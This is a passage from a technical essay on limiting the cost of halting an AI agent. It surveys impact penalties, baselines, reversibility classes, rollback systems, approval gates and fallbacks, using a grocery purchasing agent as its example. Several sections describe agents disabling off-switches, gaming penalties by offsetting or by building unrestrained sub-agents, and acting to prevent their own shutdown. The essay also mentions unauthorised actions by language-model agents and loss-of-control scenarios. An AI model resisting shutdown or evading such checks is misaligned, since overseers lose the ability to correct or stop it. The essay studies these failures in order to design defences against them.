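*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is how much of goal *i* the agent could achieve from now on if it took action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

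*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where *R* is now the task reward, *λ* is the weight of the penalty, and Scale is usually the sum of the *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅), so that the units of the extra goals don't matter. If one of the goals involved money, a cancellation fee would count.

One of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds has an off-switch. The agent can finish its task only if it disables the switch within two steps, before the episode ends. The best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases every *Q*<sub>i</sub>, and the penalty applies to increases as well as losses. The agent left the switch alone. They normally used 30 randomly generated extra goals, but found that five were enough to produce careful behaviour.

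The third measure is a bonus for keeping future jobs possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suppose that after its present task the agent will receive another, which nobody has chosen yet. The bonus is

*r* = *βD* Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*(*i*) E[*γ*<sup>max(*n*, *n*′)</sup>].

*F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the current state, and *n*′ is the number it would need from the baseline. *β* sets the importance of future tasks, and *D* spreads the bonus over the run. If a task would take five steps from the baseline, the bonus shrinks when the agent's actions have raised that to eight, but stays at the five-step level when they have cut it to three. A task that was impossible from the baseline earns no bonus, even if the agent has made it possible.

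The *max* is there to stop the agent from meddling. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. An agent without the comparison with a baseline took the sushi off the belt, because a future task might involve sushi, while an agent with the comparison left it there. In another gridworld, the agent had to collect two coins among boxes that could get stuck. An agent without the bonus caused two side effects per round, as did one rewarded only for being able to return to its starting point. The future-task agent caused none when it calculated the bonus exactly and 0.53 on average when a small neural network estimated it.

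### What to compare the result with

All three measures need a baseline, and changing it can reverse what the agent does. Researchers have mostly considered three:

- the *starting state*, meaning the world as it was on the day the agent began;
- the *never-acted* baseline, meaning the world as it would be today if the agent had done nothing all along;
- the *step-by-step* baseline, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

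A starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes that others make. In the sushi restaurant example, the starting state can't be reached again once the customer eats the dish, so the agent avoids the penalty by stopping the customer from eating it. A never-acted baseline instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway.

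The never-acted baseline also creates a problem called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. The agent is therefore still penalised after collecting the reward, because the vase is intact, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues' agents did this under most versions of the never-acted baseline. With the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalised only once, when it moves the vase, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

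Turner and colleagues compared variants of their method across five gridworlds. "Yes" in the table means that the agent behaved as well as possible.

| | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step-by-step baseline** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Never-acted baseline** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
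| **Starting-state baseline** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Step-by-step, penalising losses only** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Relative reachability, never-acted baseline** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **No penalty** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The step-by-step baseline seems best, but on its own it misses *delayed effects*. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it shatters, it would have shattered even if the agent had done nothing in that last moment, so the penalty is zero throughout. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a long time, and compares this with doing nothing from the start.

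The off-switch needs the same remedy. In Turner and colleagues' settings, a goal of staying switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actually being switched off would make it 250. A version of their agent that could not predict ahead disabled the switch.

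Even with rollouts, the penalty can fail to make an agent prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but would not reverse the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open and goes to the shop.

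### The milk contract

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a one-year milk contract with a large dairy. To keep the sums short, give it a single extra goal, buying from local farms. It could achieve 10 points of this goal without the contract and 6 with it, and cancelling the contract would bring the figure back to 10. In a separate case with no contract, a rival chain signs up the farms, and the figure falls to 3. The penalties, in points, are:

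| Baseline | Sign the contract | Leave it in place later | Cancel it later | Let the rival sign up the farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| **Never acted** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Step by step** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent has a reason to stop the rival, perhaps by buying up milk that nobody needs.

With the never-acted baseline, the agent keeps incurring the 4-point penalty for as long as the contract lasts. This is useful if the contract is no longer needed, because it gives the agent a reason to cancel. But if the agent gets credit for the saving on the day it signs, it can then cancel and keep the credit, leaving the chain with a cancellation fee and no milk supply.

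Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete. The chain would then credit the agent with the saving each month the milk stayed cheap, and the agent would no longer gain by cancelling a good contract. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after its task is done has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. They add that many tasks have no finished state, and purchasing is plainly one of these.

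It also matters what "never acted" means. For Armstrong and Levinstein, it means that nobody switched the AI on, so the chain's staff would still be buying the milk. In later papers, it means that the AI is on but does nothing, so nobody buys milk and the shelves are empty. Armstrong and Levinstein's version is better for measuring exit costs, because the comparison then includes the old software and the experienced buyers that the chain would still have. After a year, though, an agent could only guess what that world would look like.

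With the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalised 4 points when it signs and nothing afterwards. From the next day on, the contract is on both sides of the comparison, so leaving it in place adds no penalty. This is a sensible way to penalise a new contract, but it does nothing to reduce an exit cost that has already built up, and it may discourage the agent from reducing it. If each point counts as a loss of 5 and the contract has started to lose the chain 15, cancelling would gain 15 but incur a penalty of 20, so the agent keeps the contract. If the contract renews automatically unless the chain gives notice in November, the problem is the same as with the open door. The agent was penalised for the renewals when it signed, and has no further reason to send the notice.

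The step-by-step baseline also misses most of the slow losses, such as the buyers' fading skills. Those skills would have faded about as much whatever the agent did on any one day, so almost none of the loss is counted as the effect of a single action.

Worse, the comparison with doing nothing becomes less useful as the chain comes to depend on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would mean a crash at any moment, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Once the shops can't get food without the purchasing agent, doing nothing means empty shelves, and the agent could sign nearly any contract that kept them full without incurring a penalty on losses. A penalty on all change would have the opposite problem and treat every ordinary delivery as a huge impact.

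None of the three baselines suits both signing and cancelling contracts. The chain could use the step-by-step comparison to penalise the agent for new contracts, and have the director review old ones against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. The agent would then gain nothing by undoing its own work.

### Charging for gains as well as losses

The penalty for cancelling would disappear if the measure counted only losses, since cancelling a contract opens up options. But penalising only losses is what made Turner and colleagues' agent disable its off-switch. An agent that avoids a shutdown keeps its options, so it has lost nothing and pays nothing. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the never-acted baseline: agents that paid only for losses disabled the switch, and agents that paid for any change did not. (With the starting-state baseline the two teams got different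 results, so the details of the set-up matter too.)

With a single penalty, designers must therefore choose between an agent that accepts a halt and one that is willing to reduce the damage a halt would do.

Nayebi's design, which ranks five goals, suggests a possible solution. The second goal is to keep the off-switch working, and the fourth is low impact, measured by a form of attainable utility preservation with a step-by-step baseline. Because the second goal protects the switch separately, designers might be able to penalise only losses under the fourth and let the agent cancel contracts freely. Nayebi's own version penalises any change, including gains, under both goals, and nobody has shown that his proofs would still hold with this modification.

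The ranking is also severe, because Nayebi sets the weights so that a loss of options above a minimum size outweighs anything the agent could gain from its task. If this were applied literally, a purchasing agent would turn down any discount, however large, that caused such a loss. His examples of options concern the agent's controls: whether somebody can still switch it off, whether its power supply is intact, and whether its goals are unchanged. A chain would have to add its own options, such as whether the staff can read the stock record.

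### Whose options

All three measures are based on what the *agent* could still achieve. This suits the problem Turner and colleagues set out to solve, in which designers give an agent a goal, notice a mistake and correct it, and the same agent then pursues the corrected goal. If the agent has broken the factory's equipment in the meantime, the correction comes too late. After a permanent halt, however, the chain has to operate without the agent.

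Suppose the agent moves the stock record into a compact format that only it can read. Its own ability to keep the shops supplied rises from 10 to 11, while the staff's ability to do so after a halt drops from 8 to 2. Attainable utility preservation penalises the agent for the change of 1 in its own ability, and a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, every extra goal is worth zero once the episode is over, so a halt gets the same score whether it leaves the shops running or empty.

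The agent's options can serve as a stand-in for people's options because when the agent loses options, people often do too. Turner and colleagues give the examples of spilled paint, broken vases and wrecked machinery, which get in the way of almost everyone's plans. The argument is reasonable for physical damage. It is much weaker for dependence, because dependence is the gap between what the chain can do with the agent and without it, and a measure of the agent's abilities covers only one side of that gap.

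A better-aimed penalty would be

Σ<sub>i</sub> max(*W*<sub>i</sub>(∅) − *W*<sub>i</sub>(*a*), 0),

where *W*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is how well people could carry out task *i* if the agent took action *a* and then halted for good. In the example, the agent would pay 6 for its clever format. Carey and Everitt's caution sets a minimum for how things stand after a halt, and this penalty would charge the agent for each step down towards it.

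*W* is harder to calculate than *Q*. An agent can work out its own prospects from its plans, but to calculate *W* it would have to predict how well a few tired buyers would manage with a spreadsheet. It would also gain from overestimating how well they would do, so someone else should supply the estimates.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Unwanted side effects remain common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person.

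Nobody can compute relative reachability for a grocery chain, since the exact version compares every possible state with every other. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the calculated values with scores from a panel of other models. The penalty for an action is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |*q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|,

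where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the score from panel member *i* and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of *U* − *λ*Δ, where *U* is its own rating of the action. After each step the weight changes:

*λ*<sub>new</sub> = *λ* + *η*(loss − *α*).

Here *α* is the rate of harm that the overseer will tolerate, and *η* sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls gradually after harmless ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at or below *α*, provided the default action is always harmless and differs from every other action in at least one panel member's scores.

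They tested this on text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored its options. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

| | Rate of violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| **Target of 15%** | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| **Target of 10%** | 10.9% | 49.0 |
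| **Target of 5%** | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| **Always the safest action** | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The player lost no reward in meeting the loosest target and about a quarter of its reward in meeting the strictest. In a separate test on programming tasks, a panel of weaker models also limited the harm done by a stronger agent, though the agent solved fewer tasks.

The panel can score anything, so one member could estimate how well the chain would manage without the agent. That would bring the penalty close to *W*. Overman and Bayati's panels judged ethics and the safety of code, so this use is untried.

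The automatic weight would be dangerous in that role. A contract's effect on the exit cost does no visible harm until somebody halts the agent, so every month without a halt would look harmless and the weight would keep falling. With *η* and *α* both at 0.1, it drops by 0.01 per step, so a weight of 0.5 would reach zero after fifty contracts with no visible harm. Overman and Bayati say that their method suits frequent harms better than extremely rare catastrophes. The chain could avoid the problem by counting each rise in the ledger's exit cost as a loss when it happens.

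A simpler penalty has also had some effect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that ask each other for favours, some of which are traps that can harm an absent team. Penalising this harm cut its rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of all favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

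### How much a penalty can do

Critics doubt that anyone can define impact without first saying what is valuable. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that produces very little waste, nearly all of it toxic, over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a purchasing agent penalised for the number of contracts might replace ten harmless standing orders with one ruinous exclusive deal.

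Turner and colleagues' results with random goals are the best answer to this, since nobody had told those agents what mattered. But nearly everything worth protecting on the test boards was a crate, a vase or a person. For more complicated settings, Turner and colleagues expect a small number of goals related to the task to work. Choosing those goals brings back some of the work of specifying values that impact measures were meant to avoid. For a halt, the list can be short, because it only has to cover what the shops need the next morning.

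The two camps also disagree about how to set the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. In their crate gridworld, side effects appeared only when the weight was small. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a powerful AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one, with no safe setting in between. Lindner and colleagues agree that tuning in fixed steps could skip the useful range.

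The warning seems right for a superintelligent AI, and gridworld results can't refute it. The penalty's weight is easier to choose for a purchasing agent, because exit costs are in money. Charging the agent for the burden each contract was expected to add would have prevented the hundred small contracts.

An agent can use sub-agents to avoid the penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through a gridworld example for attainable utility preservation. With a simple step-by-step baseline, an agent can build a helper and then do nothing, which keeps its own penalty at zero from then on while the helper pursues the task without restraint. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, inaction rollouts largely prevent this because they penalise the agent for the helper's predicted actions when it creates the helper. The purchasing agent already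 has two sub-agents, so the chain would do better to treat any contract they sign as the agent's own, just as a halt has to cover all three.

Separate agents are harder to deal with because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. If agents at twenty grocery chains each drop one small farm's milk, each agent receives only a slight penalty, but the local dairy closes.

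Some of the critics would still use the measures for another purpose. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance. The purchasing agent could then sign small contracts by itself and ask the director about any that would add more than 20 to the exit cost. It should also ask whenever the total added since the last review passes some limit. Otherwise, it would sign a hundred contracts that add 10 each without asking.

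## Making the agent's actions undoable

A penalty discourages an agent from making commitments, but a purchasing agent has to make some. Builders can also make the agent's actions easier to undo. If the chain can cancel a cheese order for a small fee, the order adds little to the exit cost.

### Sorting actions into classes

Most of the 2026 work begins by sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes: no effect on the world, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Nobody can erase a *compensable* action, but a second action can offset it, as a refund offsets a sale. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a fifth class for actions that are hard to recover from, and suggests how freely an agent should act in each class. The examples below come from the grocery chain.

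| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No effect** | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the stock record | Act |
| **Reversible** | The earlier state can come back exactly | Changing the level at which butter is reordered | Act, then notify |
| **Compensable** | A further action offsets it at a known, limited cost | Ordering cheese that the chain can cancel for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
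| **Hard to recover** | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a store manager out of the stock system | Ask every time |
| **Irreversible** | Nothing can recall or offset it | Sending one supplier's prices to another | Never without explicit approval |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen the change or acted on it. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

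A class name alone would not help a director who wanted to undo something. A useful record also gives the inverse action, who may perform it, what it costs and how long it remains possible:

| Action | Inverse | Who may perform it | Cost | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reorder level for butter | Restore the old level | Any buyer | None | Until the next order |
| Order 500 cheeses | Cancel | The agent or the director | 5% of the price | 48 hours |
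| Sign a one-year milk contract | Give notice | The director | 10 for each month left | Until the contract ends |
| Send a supplier the sales forecast | None | – | – | – |

Tools rarely come with this information. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but the marks don't include an inverse, a price or a deadline. Waghmare and Sufi compared the marks on 481 tools with their own labels and found 118 mismatches. The protocol has no mark for compensable tools, so all 13 of them ended up in other classes.

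Their own labels are drafts and may be optimistic. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI, keeping 75, moving 67 to a less recoverable class and moving 6 to a more recoverable one.

### How much of a task can be rolled back

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its *reversibility ratio*:

*ρ* = (tools with no effect + reversible tools) / all the tools available for the task.

Suppose the purchasing agent can take ten kinds of action, each with its own tool:

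| Class | Actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **No effect** | Read the stock record, look up prices, forecast sales | 3 |
| **Reversible** | Draft an order, change a reorder level | 2 |
| **Compensable** | Place an order, sign a supply contract, book a truck | 3 |
| **Irreversible** | Pay an invoice, send a supplier the sales forecast | 2 |

The ratio *ρ* is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, a run of *n* actions will contain at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* that are costly or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it looks up prices 96 times and signs four contracts, the formula gives at least 50 such actions, but the true number is four.

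The ratio can also improve without any action becoming easier to undo. Adding ten more ways to look up prices would raise it to 0.75 but leave every contract as hard to undo as before. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools, 68% have no effect or are reversible. But of the 203 tools that do change something, only 31 are reversible and 115 are irreversible.

*Revisable by Design* shows that once an agent has taken a compensable action that someone later wants undone, it cannot avoid the work of compensating for that action, however intelligent it is. For example, a better planner cannot unsend an email. Builders can reduce this work only by changing the tools or the order of steps, such as by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last.

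Zhai and colleagues also tested how much work an agent must throw away when a user changes their mind halfway through. Their method finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, and replans from there. They compared several ways of responding in 1,008 runs on simulated tasks such as planning an event. Their method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and wasted 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 3.17 and 11.41 for starting from scratch.

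This is a large saving, but the method undoes everything after the conflict, including actions that weren't mistakes. If a milk contract signed in January proved bad in September, the method would undo eight months of good orders along with it, when a director would rather cancel only the contract.

### Agents that learn to put things back

Before language-model agents, researchers hoped that machines could learn reversibility by practice. A robot in training often needs a person to reset it after it falls over or knocks something out of reach. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two behaviours together, one that attempts the task and one that returns everything to the starting position. The second can veto the first. In state *s*, the robot takes action *a* only if

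*Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*, *a*) > *Q*<sub>min</sub>,

where *Q*<sub>reset</sub> estimates how well the robot could get back afterwards. If a successful reset scores 1 and a failed one 0, this is simply the probability of getting back. With *Q*<sub>min</sub> at 0.4, the robot would refuse an action that left it a 30% chance of returning.

In a gridworld, raising *Q*<sub>min</sub> from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without adding steps to the task. A simulated robot that pushed a puck learned somewhat more slowly than usual but reached the same reward with half the resets. Another simulated robot, which ran near a cliff, needed about a tenth as many resets as usual and ended up with a higher reward.

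Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) instead estimated reversibility from the order of events. Vases are seen whole before they are broken and never whole again afterwards, so the change is probably permanent. The method estimates the probability that one state came before another. A value near 1 suggests an irreversible change, and a value near 0.5 suggests a reversible one. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to recognise irreversible states, for robots that call for human help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that Grinsztajn's method considers only a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer, and that it applies the same cut-off everywhere.

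These methods are better suited to physical damage, such as a broken vase, than to commitments such as contracts. A method that checks whether an action can be undone within a month would treat a one-year contract as permanent. In a company that often cancels contracts, it would treat signing one as reversible, however much the cancellations cost. Once someone has halted the agent, staff also can't use what it has learned about returning to an earlier state.

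### Pairing each step with another that offsets it

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed a similar problem by proposing the *saga*, which splits a long job into short steps and pairs each step with a compensating one. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then cannot get a car. It should cancel the hotel and the flight.

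A programmer can write the compensations for a fixed job in advance, but an agent decides what to do as it goes along. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model plan the whole job first, with a compensation for each step, and plan again if something unexpected happens. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, works in short batches. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS saves the state before each batch, and a separate undo agent may reverse the batch, depending on a measure of the fault's severity.

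RAC keeps a log of what the agent has done. When a tool fails, RAC retries it and then asks a language model to find an alternative. If neither works, it undoes the agent's actions in reverse order and gives the agent a report. Developers can declare which tool offsets which, and a language model guesses the rest. The log has to survive the rollback, so Zhang and Liu keep theirs outside the state that the system restores.

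Perera and colleagues tested RAC with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. RAC succeeded on 97% of tasks for an airline, 100% for a shop and 99% for a telephone company. A plain agent succeeded on 82%, 90% and 45%, and SagaLLM succeeded on 97%, 98% and 100%. These figures count a clean handover to a human as a success. On five harder planning tasks from another benchmark, REALM-Bench, nearly every run succeeded, but SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens per task, while RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, so Perera and colleagues used a version they had repaired.

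They then added three tasks with failures that the instructions had not mentioned, and ran each three times:

| Successful runs out of three | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A machine breaks down temporarily** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **A machine breaks down for good** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **The third of three flight bookings fails** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

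When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's spending limits on the second task, it replanned ten times and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations. The flight task is the closest to unwinding commitments, since the agent has to cancel two good bookings. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four systems failed it every time. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they give reason to doubt that a better model alone will solve the problem.

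### When no inverse exists

If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. The printing cannot be undone, and raising an error every time would disrupt normal work.

The tools with no compensation include both harmless ones and the most harmful ones. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a supplier the sales forecast, orders cheese and then fails to book a truck. RAC would cancel the cheese order, skip the forecast and report a completed rollback. The director would have no reason to suspect a leak. The opposite mistake, treating a harmless tool as irreversible, only adds one needless question.

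Waghmare and Sufi make that safer choice by treating unclassified tools as irreversible. A builder who doesn't want the print command treated this way can label it once as having no effect. Perera and colleagues leave other solutions, such as asking the user, to future work.

A rollback system can also show which effects it cannot undo. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary apps through the screen. TaskVM previews the steps it will reverse and marks the effects it cannot offset. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it, while two conventional agents without a restore command did so in none of eight. Over the whole benchmark, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as an agent working directly.

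In a study with 37 people, Yang and colleagues found that users trusted TaskVM more than a chat interface and felt more able to recover from mistakes, although both interfaces replayed the same execution. An undo button can reassure people even if it doesn't work, so a director should test it.

### Looking for the way back before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, searches for an inverse before the agent acts. It relies on a list, written by hand for each domain, of which tools undo which. A step with an exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensable step loses a fraction for what the compensation leaves behind, and an irreversible step scores 0. A sequence of actions scores as much as its weakest step:

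*φ* = min<sub>u</sub> *φ*(*u*).

POLAR refuses the action if it finds no complete way back or if *φ* is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in the three τ²-bench domains, and it raised the average reward in eight of the eighteen combinations. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, including gpt-oss-120B, whose reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which may have been what the customers wanted.

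Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In a separate comparison on one model, the full system gained 0.080 over an unguarded agent, while a version that refused nearly every change gained 0.087. A weak agent often does better by doing less, and the benchmark's reward does not measure how much harm a refusal prevents.

The scoring rule also fails to measure total exit costs, because it counts only the weakest step. A hundred contracts that each score 0.81 also score 0.81 together, so POLAR would approve them all.

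### Asking a person first

An *approval gate* holds an action until somebody agrees to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) places the last useful gate just before a tool call takes effect outside the system, because after that the system can no longer block the action and has to compensate for its effects. The paper also requires explicit authorisation for any action whose effects can't be compensated for. The software in its prototype made decisions in a few millionths of a second, so nearly all of the delay at a gate would come from waiting for a person.

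To estimate how often a person would have to answer, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their gate would have paused 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run and on 22% of all tool calls. It would have paused at least once in 85% of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded.

A cruder rule that required approval before every change would have paused the agent 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility saved no approvals in this test. Saving copies of private files first, so that they could be restored, removed only one approval request. The gate stopped the harmful action in all 29 traceable attacks, while the cruder rule stopped it in 18. The whole difference came from treating web browsing as a way for data to leak.

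The replay did not measure delay, but we can estimate it roughly. If the purchasing agent handles 200 tasks a day with an average of 1.6 approvals each, and each approval takes two minutes, someone has to spend more than ten hours a day on approvals. The chain would have to hire someone to do this, or the director would start approving requests without reading them.

Other arrangements would be less burdensome. The director could approve a budget for compensable actions, as Waghmare and Sufi suggest. The agent could also hold the day's payments and disclosures for a single review at five o'clock, though it would occasionally miss an offer that expired earlier in the day.

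### Where undoing falls short

A compensable action can do damage that compensation does not repair. If the agent cancels a large order, the chain can pay the dairy's cancellation fee in full, but the dairy may have already turned away another buyer, and it may trust the chain less and ask for a deposit next time. If the chain sells unsafe cheese, a refund does not undo the harm to a customer who has already eaten it.

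Disclosure is harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi class a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the readers still know what it said. If the agent accidentally reveals in an email the highest price the chain would pay for butter, the chain will still pay more after deleting the email.

The period in which an action can be undone often ends before anyone finds the fault. Say the agent places 20 orders a week and the chain can cancel each one free of charge for seven days. After ten weeks the agent has placed 200 orders, and the chain can still cancel only about 20 of them for free. If an inspector's report takes two months, the deadline has passed for every order that prompted the inspection. A "reversible" label should therefore include the date it expires.

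The same action can also be reversible in one place and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

Some of their other experiments are more worrying, because the undo appeared to work. They had an agent edit a file, let a second person change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In every trial this erased the second person's work. Deleting a database table the agent had created also removed a row somebody else had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A test that compared the result only with the starting state would have passed.

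Better methods exist for simple cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept a person's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a human.

### Reversible steps and an irreversible whole

Those experiments had one later writer and a few lines of text. A purchasing agent works among suppliers and staff, whose responses to its actions can make an easy step hard to undo. Suppose it takes three small steps in March, each of which passes any check for reversibility. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

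| Step | Cost to undo the next day | Cost to undo in September | What others did in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the dairy's weekly order | 0 | 60 | The dairy sold its milk to a rival chain |
| Move two buyers to other duties | 1 | 45 | One buyer left the company |
| Switch the tills to a new supplier's product codes | 2 | 35 | Staff relabelled every shelf |
| **Total** | **3** | **140** | |

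The exit cost rose from 3 to 140 without any further action by the agent, and the dairy, the buyer and the staff all behaved sensibly. A check when the agent acted could only have found the cost of 3, so step-by-step undo does not limit the total exit cost. The chain would need to recalculate the cost of each inverse over time, as the director does with the ledger.

Tallam notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, the purchasing agent has a delivery sub-agent that books trucks for its orders. If someone rolls back only the orders, the trucks will still go out to collect the goods.

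Stopping an agent can make its actions impossible to undo. If the overseer stops it by revoking its passwords, and a supplier's website accepts cancellations only from the agent's account, nobody can then cancel the agent's orders. Waghmare and Sufi rate an action's reversibility by what the one acting has the authority to restore. After a halt, the staff need that authority, and they may find it hard to recover from an action that the agent could have reversed. The record should name a person who could undo each action without the agent.

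Avoiding irreversible actions does not guarantee a low exit cost either. Paying an invoice is irreversible, but stopping the agent the next day does not add to the expense. A standing order for melons can be cancelled with one message, but if the agent is stopped and nobody else knows about the order, deliveries can continue until they fill a warehouse. A gate that checked only for reversibility would flag the invoice and might approve the standing order.

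Undoing the agent's actions can't remove all of the difficulty of stopping it. No tool call made the buyers' skills fade, so the agent's log contains no step to reverse.

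## Keeping people and systems that can take over

If the purchasing agent stopped, the shops would run out of food within days unless something else took over the ordering, even if the director cancelled every contract and restored every file. A *fallback* is whatever can take over that work, whether people, software or another supplier.

### How a company comes to depend on its agent

The chain has lost its old stock software and some of its experienced buyers, and its business may also have sped up. Suppose six buyers used to place 600 orders a day, and the agent places 3,000 smaller ones. Fresh goods now arrive every morning, so the chain turns its storerooms into selling space. Even with their skills intact, the six buyers could no longer run this business. The suppliers now deal with the agent's software, so they close the telephone desks that the buyers used to call.

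These losses need different remedies, because keeping a copy of the old software doesn't restore the storerooms, and training buyers doesn't help if the desk they need to call has closed.

Safety engineers treat this kind of dependence as a hazard in its own right. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) model a system as a controller sending commands to a process and look for ways the commands could fail. In one of their scenarios, the human controllers know they should take an AI offline but are unwilling to because they depend on it. The dependence may be economic or operational, as it is for the grocery chain, political, if powerful people have invested in the AI, or psychological, if managers have staked their reputations on it. A fallback helps with economic and operational dependence, but it does little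 when a director championed the agent and can't admit that it was a mistake.

### From one company to a whole economy

Several writers expect the same thing to happen to society as a whole. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world where people hand more and more of their affairs to automated systems, until they could not recover if many of those systems failed at once. He thought the failure would probably come during another crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster.

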